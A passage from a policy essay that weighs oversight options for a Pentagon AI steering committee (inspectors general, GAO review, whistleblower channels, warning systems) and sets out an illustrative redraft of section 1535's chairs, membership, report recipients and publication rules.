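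A board like this could stop a reckless general or president. It would also let unelected experts overrule elected leaders, which Feaver and Kohn say military experts must not do. Congress might reduce this problem by letting the President override the board in writing and requiring that legislators immediately receive a copy. For a committee that only makes plans, such a veto would be excessive.

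Hastings-Woodhouse's ideas about dissent would suit a planning committee better. Technical staff could report safety concerns through a channel that had to resolve them, and could stay anonymous by having someone else speak for them. She also suggests protecting whistleblowers who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Defence staff need this protection more than most, because they can go to prison for revealing classified information to a journalist.

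Urgent warnings are a harder case. In 1959 the government set up a system for rushing critical intelligence to the President and other top officials, and within a year it had cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for dangerous AI, which would send each warning to several people at once so that no single official could withhold it. But according to a 1979 account, only the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, could send the older system's messages to their final destination. An AI version would need at least one route that didn't pass through the department.

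An inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, could check whether the committee was doing its job. The Pentagon already has one, whose staff are cleared to handle classified information. But the defense secretary can block some investigations that involve war plans or intelligence, and the President can dismiss the inspector general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

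GAO might therefore be a better choice. It works for Congress, and the President can't dismiss its head. Its auditors also found the long lapse in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, so they have done very similar work. But they would have more trouble than an inspector general getting intelligence files.

### An illustration: four changes to section 1535

Congress could combine several of these ideas without moving the Steering Committee out of the Pentagon. The wording in the right column of this table is illustrative and does not come from a bill before Congress.

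| Clause | The law now | Illustrative redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs | The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | "The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Deputy Secretary of Commerce shall serve as co-chairs. Either may refer a disagreement to the President." |
| Members | Thirteen defence offices, plus others the defense secretary may choose | Add: "the Deputy Secretary of Commerce; one senior official each from the Departments of Energy, Homeland Security, Labor, and Health and Human Services; and two independent experts with no financial interest in an AI developer, whom the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce shall appoint jointly." |
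| Recipients | The congressional defence committees | "The co-chairs shall submit the report, with any member's separate views, at the same time to the President, the congressional defense committees, and the committees of each chamber that oversee intelligence, commerce, labor and health." |
| Publication | The deputy secretary of defense publishes the unclassified part, with no deadline | "Within 30 days the co-chairs shall publish the unclassified report and a list of the subjects in any classified annex, with a reason for withholding each. The Comptroller General shall review those reasons within 90 days." |

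Changing the chairs would address the complaint that one department controls both the agenda and the draft. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would keep a seat, so the committee would still have a senior officer's advice. The right to go to the President follows the example of the Military Liaison Committee, which could challenge the civilian atomic commission through the service secretaries.

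Having two chairs from different departments would slow decisions, since they could block each other for months and a busy President might not want to settle their disputes. Feaver and Kohn also describe how officers tend to resist civilians outside their chain of command as "the wrong civilian". A Commerce official asking about war plans should expect that reaction. Because both chairs would work for the President, the change would do little to stop a President who wanted to misuse AI.

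The extra members would mainly broaden the narrow view of a defence committee. A Labor Department official would have to be present when the committee wrote its forecast, and a Homeland Security official could object if the plan gave soldiers a job that belonged to civilians. Defence offices would still hold thirteen of the twenty named seats, but the committee has no voting rule, so a well-informed minority could have some influence.

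A bigger committee would be slower and would leak more. The outside experts would cause the most problems, because including them could subject the committee to the open-meetings law under which the National Security Commission on AI lost a lawsuit. It would also be hard to find experts who understood the strongest models and had no stake in the companies that make them. Legislators might prefer to choose the experts themselves, but the Constitution generally prevents Congress from appointing people who make policy for the executive branch.

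Sending the report to more committees would answer the objection about the armed services committees. It would also follow Forethought's advice to inform legislators from every major party. Sending it to the President and Congress together would stop either the Pentagon or the White House from holding it back. Separate views would show elected leaders where the experts disagreed and give them more than one "best" answer.

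More readers would make a leak more likely, and some of these committees rarely handle secret material. Congress could limit the annex to the intelligence and defence committees and the senior members of both parties on the others. Those members would then know something their colleagues didn't, which is awkward but much better than nobody outside defence knowing.

The publication rule would make unnecessary secrecy more embarrassing. If the list showed that the committee had withheld its whole section on human override, voters could ask why. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, couldn't declassify anything but could tell Congress that a reason for withholding material was poor. Even a list of subjects might help a rival, and officials might respond by making the headings vague. A heading such as "Operational matters" would satisfy the clause without informing the public, so the reviewers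 would need to read the annex as well as the list.

Of the four changes, sending the report to more legislators would be the easiest to make quickly. The report is due at the end of January, which is too soon for new chairs and members to do much. But the report itself wouldn't have to change, and the defense secretary could order the wider distribution without waiting for Congress.
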